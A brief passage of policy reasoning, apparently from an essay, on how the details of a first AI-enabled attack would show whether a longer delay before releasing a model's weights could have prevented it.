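The details of a first attack would also show whether a longer delay could have prevented it. If the attackers used an ordinary chatbot account, the provider's safeguards would be the obvious thing to examine. If they used a model that had been public for years to exploit a flaw that had never been fixed, delaying the model's release by a few more months would probably have made no difference. The case for a longer delay would be strongest if they used newly published weights while defenders were still installing fixes.
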